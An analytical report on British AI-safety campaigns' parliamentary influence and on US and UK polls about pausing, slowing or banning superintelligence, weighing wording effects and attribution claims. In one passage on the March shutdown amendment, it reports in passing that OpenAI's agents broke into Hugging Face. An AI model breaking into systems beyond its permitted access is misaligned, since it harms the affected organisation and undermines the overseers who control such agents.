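| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | About 9 | About 9 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 3 years | About 17 | At most 17 |
| Results UK, on international development | Over 375 | 40 years | About 9 | Unknown |

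The authors conclude that ControlAI was among the fastest campaigns at gathering lawmakers' signatures, matched only by the People's Pledge and the Big Ask, both of which had far more advantages. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, and 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs as part of Friends of the Earth's Big Ask. ControlAI started without political contacts, celebrity supporters or an established organisation behind it.

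ControlAI's rate of 94 signatures a year includes peers and devolved politicians, while the People's Pledge and the Big Ask counted only MPs. Peers can probably sign more freely because they have no voters to answer to. ControlAI signed up MPs at less than half the rate of the People's Pledge and about the same rate as Zero Hour. The averages also make ControlAI look faster relative to Zero Hour, because they cover only ControlAI's first 16 months but five and a half years of Zero Hour, which may have started just as fast and slowed later.

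The share of politicians recruited has a similar problem. lgonza reports that ControlAI recruited 8.9% of all parliamentarians and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited 6.8% of councillors. The 8.9% counts 32 devolved politicians among the recruits, but it implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians, roughly the membership of the two Westminster houses alone. Counting only the 93 recruits at Westminster gives 6.6%.

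The post also claims that ControlAI gained more supporters in Parliament per member of its parliamentary staff than Zero Hour did. ControlAI gained about 31 a year per adviser, while Zero Hour gained between 22 and 45 per person, depending on whether one or two people did this work. These staffing estimates are too rough to show which was more efficient. The calculation also leaves out the unpaid work of Zero Hour's more than 75,000 registered supporters.

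The difficulty of a campaign's request is partly a matter of judgement. lgonza rates the difficulty of ControlAI's request as high because signers publicly support controversial regulation on an unfamiliar subject, whereas joining the Big Ask meant signing an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that commits an MP to very little. The comparison seems fair, but ControlAI's statement referred to an existing government promise, which made it easier to sign than a call for something new. The campaign also drew on the famous signatories of the 2023 extinction statement, so it started with some elite endorsement.

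The paper acknowledges that signatures aren't policy, that it can't separate ControlAI's method from the skill of its staff, and that some signers might have reached the same view from the news. It still argues that ControlAI was clearly the main reason British lawmakers spoke out, because lawmakers in other countries had not done so in the same way. This is reasonable, but Britain also differed in other ways. It hosted the first international AI safety summit and has Google DeepMind's headquarters, and PauseAI UK believes British politicians were already more aware of the risks than those in similar countries.

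Based on the comparison, the paper recommends funding ControlAI as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. The figures don't support so strong a conclusion. They show that a small team with no contacts recruited MPs about as fast as a respectable climate campaign, which is impressive, but they provide little evidence about whether the signatures make extinction less likely.

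### What ControlAI did and what others did

The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026, and ControlAI claims that its work led to both debates. The official record, republished by Parallel Parliament (2026), shows that Lord Fairfax secured the debate on 8 January. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that Lord Hunt secured the one on 29 January, in which Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, thanked ControlAI for its support. Her thanks are good evidence that ControlAI helped at least one speaker, but they don't show what it did. She also took two debates in a month as a sign of growing concern, though they are weaker evidence of this if the same campaign prompted both.

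In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, tabled an amendment to a cyber security bill. The amendment, which ControlAI helped to draft, would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties supported it, but the government did not, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four months later, so the break-in can't have prompted the amendment.

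ControlAI's role in Sobel's next proposal is even clearer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains that the group had help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, in writing a bill to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI was publicly known as the drafter by 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel introduced the bill the next day under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Without ControlAI, Sobel might still have proposed an AI bill, but its text would have been different.

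According to Mondaq (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because of its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Most definitions, including the Future of Life Institute's, instead compare an AI system's abilities with those of humans. Sobel's ban would cover a system that could disable the army even if it were worse than humans at other tasks, so support for the bill and for the institute's statement can't simply be added together.

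In a letter on 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. ControlAI published the letter, but it is unclear who wrote it.

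These signatures are better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 on ControlAI's statement, because the government had already refused to back the bill, so Labour MPs who signed were openly disagreeing with their own prime minister. At most 70 of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster, about three-quarters, took this further step. Comparing the two lists of names would show how many did.

| Date in 2026 | Event | ControlAI's part | Others' part |
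|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 29 January | Lords debates on superintelligence | Supported at least one speaker | Fairfax and Hunt secured them |
| 18 March | Amendment on emergency shutdowns | Helped to draft it | Sobel tabled it with 11 MPs' support |
| 8 September | Bill to prohibit superintelligence | Drafted it | Sobel introduced it |
| 11 September | Letter to the prime minister | Published it | More than 70 MPs and peers signed it |
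| 14 September | Human rights committee's call for an AI bill | None known | Sobel chaired the committee |
| 19 November | Commons debate on regulating advanced AI | None known | Ben Lake was due to lead it |

Some of the parliamentary pressure for AI regulation had origins other than ControlAI's campaign. In June, Lord Holmes argued for an AI bill on economic, social, democratic and psychological grounds, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI* reported that the committee Sobel chairs wanted a law mainly to protect privacy and other rights. The Labour MP Darren Jones wrote his own open letter urging the United Nations to step in, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Attributing every mention of AI regulation in Parliament to ControlAI's campaign would greatly exaggerate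 its effect.

### The government's refusal and the second reading

On the day Sobel introduced his bill, the government announced that it would not back it, though it was "exploring" narrower national security measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). The government also rejected amendments from members of the Lords that would have created shutdown powers like those Sobel proposed in March. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop others from developing or misusing it.

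lgonza found at least 530 documented meetings between ministers and AI companies or their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one between ministers and ControlAI. The comparison is uneven, as lgonza acknowledges, because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, but it suggests why a campaign could win many signatures in Parliament without changing the government's position.

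Sobel's bill was due for its second reading in the Commons, the first debate on a bill's general principles, on 13 November. It is unclear what happened that day, but MPs probably did not hold a full debate on the bill, because Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate planned for 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber.

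Bills like Sobel's rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and a shout of "Object" can stop one that MPs have not finished debating. An objection stopped the Climate and Nature Bill in July 2025, according to Westminster Brief, even though Zero Hour had collected the support of 192 MPs for it over the years. ControlAI had about 46, and even four times as many would probably not have got Sobel's bill through against the government's wishes.

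### The letter to Demis Hassabis

PauseAI UK has a more promising claim to have changed a company's behaviour. Its August 2025 letter to Demis Hassabis, which PauseAI UK says 63 politicians signed, accused Google DeepMind of breaking its public safety commitments. The AI Security Institute did not have access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, but it got early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter.

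Process tracing is a way to investigate a single case like this, where we can't observe what Google would have done without a letter. An investigator breaks the causal claim into steps, looks for evidence of each one, and asks how likely that evidence would be if the claim were false.

| Step | Evidence so far | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Google withheld early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro | TIME's reporting, according to PauseAI UK | Already established |
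| Senior staff knew of the letter | None published | A reply to the politicians, or emails passing the letter on |
| They reconsidered access because of it | None published | Minutes or emails that cite the letter in a discussion of access |
| Google changed its plan | None published | A plan from before August 2025 to release Gemini 3 Pro without early access |
| The institute got early access | PauseAI UK's account | Dated confirmation from the institute or Google |

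The beginning and end of this chain have some published support, but the steps in between, which would show the letter's influence, have none.

Evidence that Google and the institute had already agreed on early access to Gemini 3 Pro in July 2025 would rule out the claim that the letter caused it. Researchers call this a hoop test, because a claim has to get through it to survive. A "smoking gun", such as an email from a Google executive ordering early access to avoid more trouble with MPs, would nearly prove the claim, but its absence would prove little, since executives seldom write such things down.

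The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much likelier it is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability if it is false)

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the letter made the difference. If it did, early access was certain to follow, but suppose early access was also 80% likely without the letter, because the company might have returned to testing with the institute anyway. Early access is then only 1.25 times as likely if the letter made the difference, so news of it raises the chance from 20% to about 24%. Now suppose the executive's email turns up, and that such an email had a 30% chance of existing if the letter made the difference and a 1% chance if it didn't. The email multiplies the odds by 30, which raises the chance to about 90%. These probabilities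 are invented, but for any plausible numbers the timing alone is weak evidence.

Interviews with the institute's staff would probably be easier to get than Google's emails. The staff could say when they asked for access to Gemini 3 Pro, whether Google resisted, and whether anyone mentioned the politicians. Knowing what other AI companies did that autumn would also help. If several that had received no letter also began giving the institute earlier access, government pressure would be a more likely explanation.

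PauseAI UK proposed a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, Parliament's second debating chamber, in December 2025. It sent every MP a memo and says it drafted some of the speeches. Several signers of the Hassabis letter spoke in the debate. A commenter asked how many MPs had used PauseAI UK's notes, which the group could find out by comparing its drafts with the official record.

### The prime minister's G20 plan

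On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a committee of MPs that controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's G20 year, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). More than 70 lawmakers had asked him in September to use the G20 presidency for an international agreement. Campaigners could plausibly claim some credit, although he did not adopt the lawmakers' other request, a ban.

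10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives a different account of what alarmed him. It cites his conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI laboratories, and the institute's letter to him about growing risks. He also told the MPs that attackers had used AI tools in a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The lawmakers' letter may have helped to put AI on the G20 agenda, but each of these would be enough to explain why it is there. Early drafts of the agenda would be the most useful evidence, because if AI was already at the top before 11 September, the lawmakers' letter can't have put it there.

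## American polls on pausing or slowing AI

Polls are the main evidence on what Americans think of the campaigns' demands, since most will never sign an open letter or join a march. Since 2023, pollsters have asked whether to pause AI development, whether it should go more slowly, whether to ban superintelligence, and whether AI is harmful or worrying. The same person can answer these four kinds of question very differently. In September 2026, CBS News reported a poll that campaigners and AI companies could both quote in their favour (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Americans wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

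### A pause

The best-known early figure comes from YouGov (2023), which found 69% support for "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development" among 20,810 adults polled on 3 April 2023. YouGov began the question by telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter asking for a pause, and quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity".

*US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports that support was between 58% and 61% in another YouGov poll from about the same time, depending on which of three versions of the question people saw. Elsey and Moss, who work at the think tank Rethink Priorities, ran their own poll on 14 April. They told people that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, included the view of other technology leaders who disagreed, and found 51% support.

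Two more results from 2023 are even further apart. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a summary of about 28 surveys, lists a poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution, in which 49% supported a legally enforced pause. The AIMS survey by the Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies attitudes to AI and its moral status, found 69% support for a six-month pause.

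Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reported 67% support for a pause until stronger regulations are in place. Verasight, a polling company, paid for the survey itself. A few weeks later, a poll for the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

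| Date | Pollster or sponsor | Sample | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 adults | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, naming the letter by over 1,000 technology leaders | 69% | 13% |
| Spring 2023 | YouGov, as Elsey and Moss report | Adults | The same kind of pause, in three versions | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| 14 April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults | Pause on certain AI research, with technology leaders' views on both sides | 51% | 25% |
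| 2023 | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | Not given | "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49% | 25% |
| 2023 | Sentience Institute | Adults | Six-month pause on AI development | 69% | Not given |
| 30 July–4 August 2025 | Verasight | 1,509 adults | Temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% | 16% |
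| 29 September–5 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults | Immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% | Not given |

YouGov's 69% is at least eight points higher than the result for any of the three versions of the question in its other poll, none of which got above 61%. The difference probably comes from who answered, or from asking the question on its own instead of in a longer survey about AI. The question's mention of so many technology leaders is a less likely explanation, because one of the versions in the other poll also mentioned more than 1,000 of them. Opinion is also unlikely to have moved that far in so short a time. A sample of 20,810 makes random error tiny, but it doesn't remove errors caused by who answered or how the question was asked.

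Counter-arguments also seem to matter less than one might expect. One of YouGov's three versions included a short statement against the pause, and it got 60% support and 21% opposition, in the middle of the range. Elsey and Moss suggest that their lower figure may be due to more neutral wording, but part of the difference probably comes from the answer options. In their poll, 20% chose a neutral answer and 4% didn't know, while about 19% took neither side in YouGov's version with the opposing statement. Those extra five points could account for about half of the nine-point gap in support.

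The share of people who don't take a side can greatly change a poll's headline figure. AI Impacts lists two further YouGov results for a question it describes in the same words as the April one. In the first, 56% supported the pause and 20% opposed it. In the second, 80% supported it and 19% opposed it, leaving almost nobody undecided. Without the undecided, support in the first poll would have been 74%. If the second poll didn't offer a "don't know" answer, that could explain most of the difference, but not all of it. It is also unclear whether the two polls questioned the same kind of people.

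Attaching a condition to a pause probably raises support too. A pause "until stronger regulations are in place" appeals both to people who expect those regulations within a year and to people who think adequate ones will never come. Verasight also told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause, without mentioning that others opposed it. The AI Policy Institute's question instead mentioned a drawback, legal enforcement, and got the lowest figure in the table. No pollster seems to have compared support for a pause with and without a condition, either among the same people or between random halves of one sample, so the size of the effect is unknown.

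No pollster seems to have repeated a pause question in identical words from 2023 to 2026, so these polls can't show whether the campaigns' central demand has become more popular since the campaigns began. Comparing YouGov's 69% with the Future of Life Institute's 64% suggests a slight fall in support over two and a half years, while starting from Rethink Priorities' 51% suggests a large rise. The polls are good evidence that more Americans support a pause than oppose one, since that was true in every poll that published both figures.

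### A slower pace

More people say they want AI to slow down than say they want a pause, at least when the alternative is speeding up. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported on a 2023 survey of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, in which 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. (AI Impacts gives 12% for what seems to be the same question.)

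In the same year, the research company Public First offered a third answer, to continue at around the same pace. It was the most popular, at 39%, while only 33% wanted to slow down and 11% wanted to accelerate. Without a middle answer, people who are content with the current pace have to choose a side, and most of them apparently choose caution.

In the AI Policy Institute's surveys, support also fell as the proposal became more demanding. According to AI Impacts, 82% agreed that "we should go slowly and deliberately", 72% wanted to slow development and deployment, and 62% thought it would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly. Support for the legally enforced pause was 49%. The 82% came after people had read brief arguments, so it isn't directly comparable with the 72%. Still, quoting the 82% as support for a pause would overstate that support by 33 points, even within one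 sponsor's figures.

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), an article on a Fox News poll, has a similar gap between its headline and the poll's wording. Voters chose between a careful approach that manages potential risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, even though the mention of China gave them a good reason to choose speed. But "careful" doesn't necessarily mean slow. An AI company could test its models thoroughly, release a new one every month, and still say it was being careful.

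| Date | Pollster or sponsor | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Public First | Not given | Accelerate, same pace or slow | 11%, 39%, 33% |
| Summer 2023 | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | 1,001 people | Slow down or speed up | 72%, 8% |
| 2023 | Sentience Institute | Adults | Too fast, fine or too slow | 49%, 30%, 2.5% (19% uncertain) |
| 12–15 December 2025 | Fox News | 1,001 registered voters | Careful or rapid | About 80%, 20% |
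| Published October 2026 | AP-NORC | Adults | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |

The AP-NORC figures come from a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Among people who gave an opinion, the share who thought AI was moving too fast rose by about four points, from 60% in the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey to 64% in the AP-NORC poll. Differences between the two pollsters' samples or wording could easily produce a rise that small. The gap is 15 points if the 2023 figure is taken from all respondents (49%), but 19% of them were uncertain, while hardly anyone in the 2026 poll was.

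Opinion may have become more partisan. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss found no difference between Democrats and Republicans in their views on a pause. In the later AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The two questions were different, so Republicans might have been less likely to say "too fast" in 2023 as well. But President Trump had publicly opposed slowing AI down by the second poll, and some of his supporters may have followed him.

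Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 51% of adults said AI was developing faster than they had expected. This result measures surprise and belongs in none of the four groups, since someone enthusiastic about the latest models could give the same answer.

### A ban on superintelligence

Americans' views on a ban depend on whether the pollster asks about AI in general or only AI that surpasses humans. CBS News found very little support for stopping AI completely, and AI Impacts concluded in 2023 that most people favoured a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. But in the Sentience Institute's survey that year, 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) found that 69% agreed superintelligence should be prohibited until scientists broadly agree it can be developed safely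 and the public strongly supports developing it.

| Date | Sponsor | Sample | Question | For |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Sentience Institute | Adults | Ban on general AI that is smarter than humans | 63% |
| 29 September–5 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever | 64% |
| 19–20 February 2026 | Future of Life Institute | 1,004 likely voters | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety, with strong public support | 69% (9% against) |

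The 64% in the 2025 poll combines people who want to wait for proof of safety with people who never want superhuman AI. The institute gives separate shares for "expert-level" AI, which 40% would halt until it is proven safe and controllable and 17% would never develop. Most support for stopping expert-level AI is therefore conditional. If the same is true of superhuman AI, many of the 64% would change their answer once they believed it was proven safe, and an AI company's announcement might convince some of them.

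Respondents in the 2025 poll also read short definitions of expert-level and superhuman AI before answering. Their answers were therefore better informed than most but less typical, because few Americans have superintelligence explained to them before they form a view of it. A sample that hadn't read the definitions might have included many more people with no opinion.

The 2026 poll asked people how far they agreed with a principle, which may have inflated agreement because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. The Sentience Institute found that 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when asked about opposition instead. These figures add up to 108%, so at least some answers depended on how the question was worded. A pollster could reduce this problem by asking half the sample instead whether companies should be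 free to develop superintelligence.

The institute finished its 2025 poll more than two weeks before launching its Statement on Superintelligence, so the poll could have been a baseline for measuring whether support changed in the months after the launch. But in 2026 the institute changed the question and interviewed likely voters rather than all adults. Either change could explain the difference between 64% and 69%, and the second poll had a margin of error of 4.7 points.

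### Trends in harm and concern

Questions about general harm and concern are the least useful for learning what people want governments to do, but they are better for following trends because pollsters have repeated some of them. The longest series here comes from Gallup and Bentley University. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

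This measure of public concern fell between 2023 and 2025, while the campaigns grew, and then rose eight points in a year. Over the full three years it showed no real change. A comparison that starts in 2025 shows only the rise and omits the campaigns' earlier years.

The national total does not show the large increase among young adults. The share of people aged 18 to 29 who saw more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. If this group makes up about a fifth of adults, the share among older adults must have fallen by about five points between 2023 and 2026.

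| Question | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| The same, aged 18 to 29 | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| Gallup: AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years | 75% | 75% | 73% | 79% |
| Quinnipiac University: AI will do more harm than good in your day-to-day life | – | – | 44% | 55% |
| Fox News: extremely or very worried about AI | 56% | – | 63% | – |
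| YouGov: concerned that AI could end the human race | 46% | – | 37% | – |

Quinnipiac's increase of 11 points is larger than Gallup's, but its series began in April 2025, the year of Gallup's low point, so it is impossible to tell whether 55% is a new high or a return to an earlier level. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Among people with an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose by about eight points, from 54% to 62%.

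Fox News and YouGov polls moved in opposite directions over roughly the same two years. Balara reports that the share of voters extremely or very worried about AI rose seven points, to 63%, between late 2023 and December 2025. In YouGov's polls, the share concerned about AI ending the human race fell from 46% in 2023, according to Elsey and Moss, to 37% in March 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. Worry about AI could have grown because of jobs and schools while worry about extinction fell. The two YouGov questions may also have been worded slightly differently. Either way, a rise in general worry isn't evidence that people have accepted the campaigns' main argument.

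Public estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on the question. In the 2023 YouGov poll, which set no time limit, 44% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. When Elsey and Moss set a limit of 50 years, 22% thought it at least moderately likely, and with a limit of ten years only 9% did. Campaigners and sceptics could therefore each quote a figure that suited their case. AI Impacts found similar variation between surveys that asked for the probability of extinction by 2100, with a median answer of 1% in one and 15% in another. Most people had probably never thought about the question before being polled.

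In the latest poll on harm, from ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in October 2026, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The 57% was well above the 39% in Gallup's 2026 survey, but Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. In the October poll, 33% also saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% for AI eliminating many jobs.

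Offering a middle answer can affect measured optimism just as much. In early 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, and a few months later Rethink Priorities found 48%. Elsey and Moss point out that Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something frightening. The answer options probably mattered too. Monmouth let people say that AI would do equal good and harm, and 46% did. Rethink Priorities let people lean slightly to one side, and only 19% chose the middle. Gallup's question also includes an "equal" answer, and only 9% chose "more good" in 2026.

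### Sponsors

On comparable questions, the Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute found no more support for pausing or slowing AI than other pollsters did, although both want AI companies to slow down and it is reasonable to suspect their polls for that reason. The Future of Life Institute found 64% support for an immediate pause in autumn 2025, slightly below the 67% Verasight found that summer. The AI Policy Institute published the lowest support for a pause of any poll discussed here.

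Sponsorship matters more in the choice of questions. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked voters to choose between two visions of AI. The first combined promises of human control, protection for children, strong privacy rights and accountable companies. The second favoured fast progress, few heavy rules and letting markets decide. Voters preferred the first by 80% to 10%, which the institute called "a clear public mandate". But voters who wanted to protect children from chatbots and had no objection to rapid research still had to choose one, and most of them would surely have chosen the first, so the result is weak evidence of support for any single item in it.

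The institute gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks, which included questions about politicians who don't exist. This helps reduce the influence of people who click at random, but it doesn't correct for the bias of a one-sided question.

### Whether AI affects votes

People can support a pause when asked but rarely think about it otherwise. In April 2023, the same month as the polls with majorities for a pause, Elsey and Moss found that 72% of adults worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. When they asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. In Gallup's 2023 surveys on the country's most important problem, fewer than 1% named AI, according to AI Impacts.

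Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reported that AI had entered the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears for the first time in 2026. That was also the first year the survey asked about the AI fears that made the list, so they might have ranked just as high in 2023. In April 2026, 51.9% of 1,221 adults were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics, which put this fear third, behind corrupt officials and a new world war. Fear of AI harming the economy came seventh.

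Figures from the November 2026 midterm elections seem to contradict each other. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling company Cygnal, as saying that AI was "the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote". Yet *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. The CBS figure may not be independent confirmation, because American television networks have often shared one exit poll.

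| Date | Pollster | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Gallup | Most important problem facing the country | AI under 1% |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | Single most likely cause of human extinction | AI 4% |
| April 2026 | Chapman University | Afraid or very afraid of AI harming politics | 51.9% |
| November 2026 | Cygnal | What drove people's votes | AI 1% |
| November 2026 | NBC News exit poll | How much data centres mattered to people's votes | 23% crucial, 33% major |

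Question format probably explains much of the contrast. The low figures come from questions that made people choose among issues, and the high ones from questions that let them rate an issue on its own. A voter who cares most about food prices but also dislikes a data centre planned nearby could truthfully choose prices in one poll and call data centres a major factor in the other. Nazzaro and Frazin write that voters' top concerns were the economy, fuel costs, corruption and the state of democracy.

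Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of concern about AI risk. In March 2026, 65% of Americans opposed building one in their community, according to Quinnipiac University. Of the opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so opponents could not cite fear of superintelligence. Views on AI did play some part, since CBS News found that voters who saw AI as more harmful than helpful opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them.

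Mills reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests that November. Because these votes decided real outcomes, they are stronger evidence of commitment than poll answers. They show that people will act against the AI industry when they can stop a specific building. But voters give up little by blocking a building, and they can do so without having any opinion about frontier AI.

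Some pollsters ask voters directly whether a politician's position would change their vote. In December 2025, the advocacy group Demand Progress, which was campaigning against federal plans to stop states from regulating AI, published a poll of 2,257 likely voters about those plans. According to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who backed such a bill. The question left out everything else a voter would weigh, such as the candidate's opponent, and most of those Democrats would probably still vote for their party's candidate in November.

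PauseAI's leaders argue that politicians don't act on AI risk because voters don't reward them for it. Cygnal's 1% figure fits that view, but other results from the same election suggest that candidates can gain from taking on the AI industry. Sherrod Brown made data centres a central part of his campaign in Ohio and won a Senate seat, although voters unhappy with the economy also favoured him, according to CBS News (2026). Buchanan said that voters wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies and data centres, as well as health insurers and drug companies. No pollster seems to have asked voters whether a candidate's support for a pause would win or lose their vote.

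## British polls on pausing or slowing AI

British pollsters have mostly asked about rules, safety checks and bans on superhuman AI, and less often about pausing or slowing AI. Large majorities want proof that AI is safe before companies release it, and smaller majorities would ban AI that is smarter than humans. Support is much lower for stopping AI research in general, or for slowing down if China would then take the lead.

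### The ControlAI poll of January 2025

YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults online for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025, the month after the group began approaching British lawmakers. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025), a TIME article, reported that 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release and that 60% would outlaw the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) lists the same percentages but describes the questions differently, with 87% supporting a safety regime for AI development and 60% supporting a prohibition on AI that could become smarter than humans.

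Neither account quotes the questions. The difference between release and development matters because a law about release would let a company build a dangerous system and use it privately, while a law about development could stop the company from building it.

ControlAI also found that 75% would prohibit AI that could break out of its environment and 63% would prohibit AI that could improve itself. People seem more willing to ban a dangerous behaviour than a level of ability. Support for halting the "quick development" of superintelligence was 73%, but someone who wanted companies to build it slowly could agree and still oppose a ban. Quoting the 73% as support for a ban would overstate it by 13 points.

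ControlAI published only the shares in favour. 60% would ban smarter-than-human AI, but the share opposed could have been 10% or 35%, a difference that would matter to a politician. Random error is only about two points with a sample this large, so the missing question wording and opposition figures are bigger problems.

Another British poll supports the 87% figure. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* found that 89% agreed that AI products and services should not be rolled out until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". Mentioning the delay evidently did not deter many people. But the question covered all AI products, so some people may have been thinking of a faulty medical app rather than frontier AI.

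The evidence for ControlAI's figure of 60% support for a ban is weaker. *What does the public think about AI* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports a Public First poll of British adults, taken before the 2024 general election was called, in which 51% thought trying to create a superintelligence was a bad idea and 21% thought it was a good one. The 51% is nine points below ControlAI's figure, even though one would expect more people to call something a bad idea than to want it outlawed. The other 28% took neither side, and some of them might have supported a ban if they had been asked to choose. ControlAI's respondents may also have answered several questions about dangerous AI before the one about a ban.

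### Slowing down and stopping

In an earlier YouGov poll for ControlAI, conducted on 18 and 19 October 2023, 57% supported slowing the increase in AI's capabilities and 24% opposed it (ControlAI, *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation*, 2023). A later Public First poll included the current pace as an option. Dupont and colleagues found that 40% in that poll wanted to slow the development of advanced AI, 35% wanted to keep to about the same pace and 10% wanted to accelerate it. Offering a middle option seems to lower support for slowing down in Britain too. Campaigners could cite the 57% from the first poll, while AI companies could cite the 45% in the second who wanted the current pace or a faster one.

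Public First also asked people to choose between two aims for Britain. While 39% chose to develop AI rapidly and have the world's most powerful systems, 43% chose to develop AI responsibly, even if that meant slowing down and letting countries like China take the lead. Another 18% didn't know. This is probably the hardest test of support for a slowdown in any of these polls, because the question included a specific drawback.

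A ban on new AI research was the least popular proposal. Only 17% wanted one immediately, and 40% called it a bad idea. Dupont and colleagues write that it was the only policy they tested that more people rejected than wanted immediately. Around half were open to it at some point, so roughly a third must have wanted to keep it as a future option. A pause that takes effect only if AI becomes more dangerous might therefore be much more popular than an immediate one.

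A ban on all AI research would also stop work on medical diagnosis and other uses that many people like, while ControlAI asked only about AI smarter than humans. The 17% and 60% results are therefore compatible, but neither measures support for the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023.

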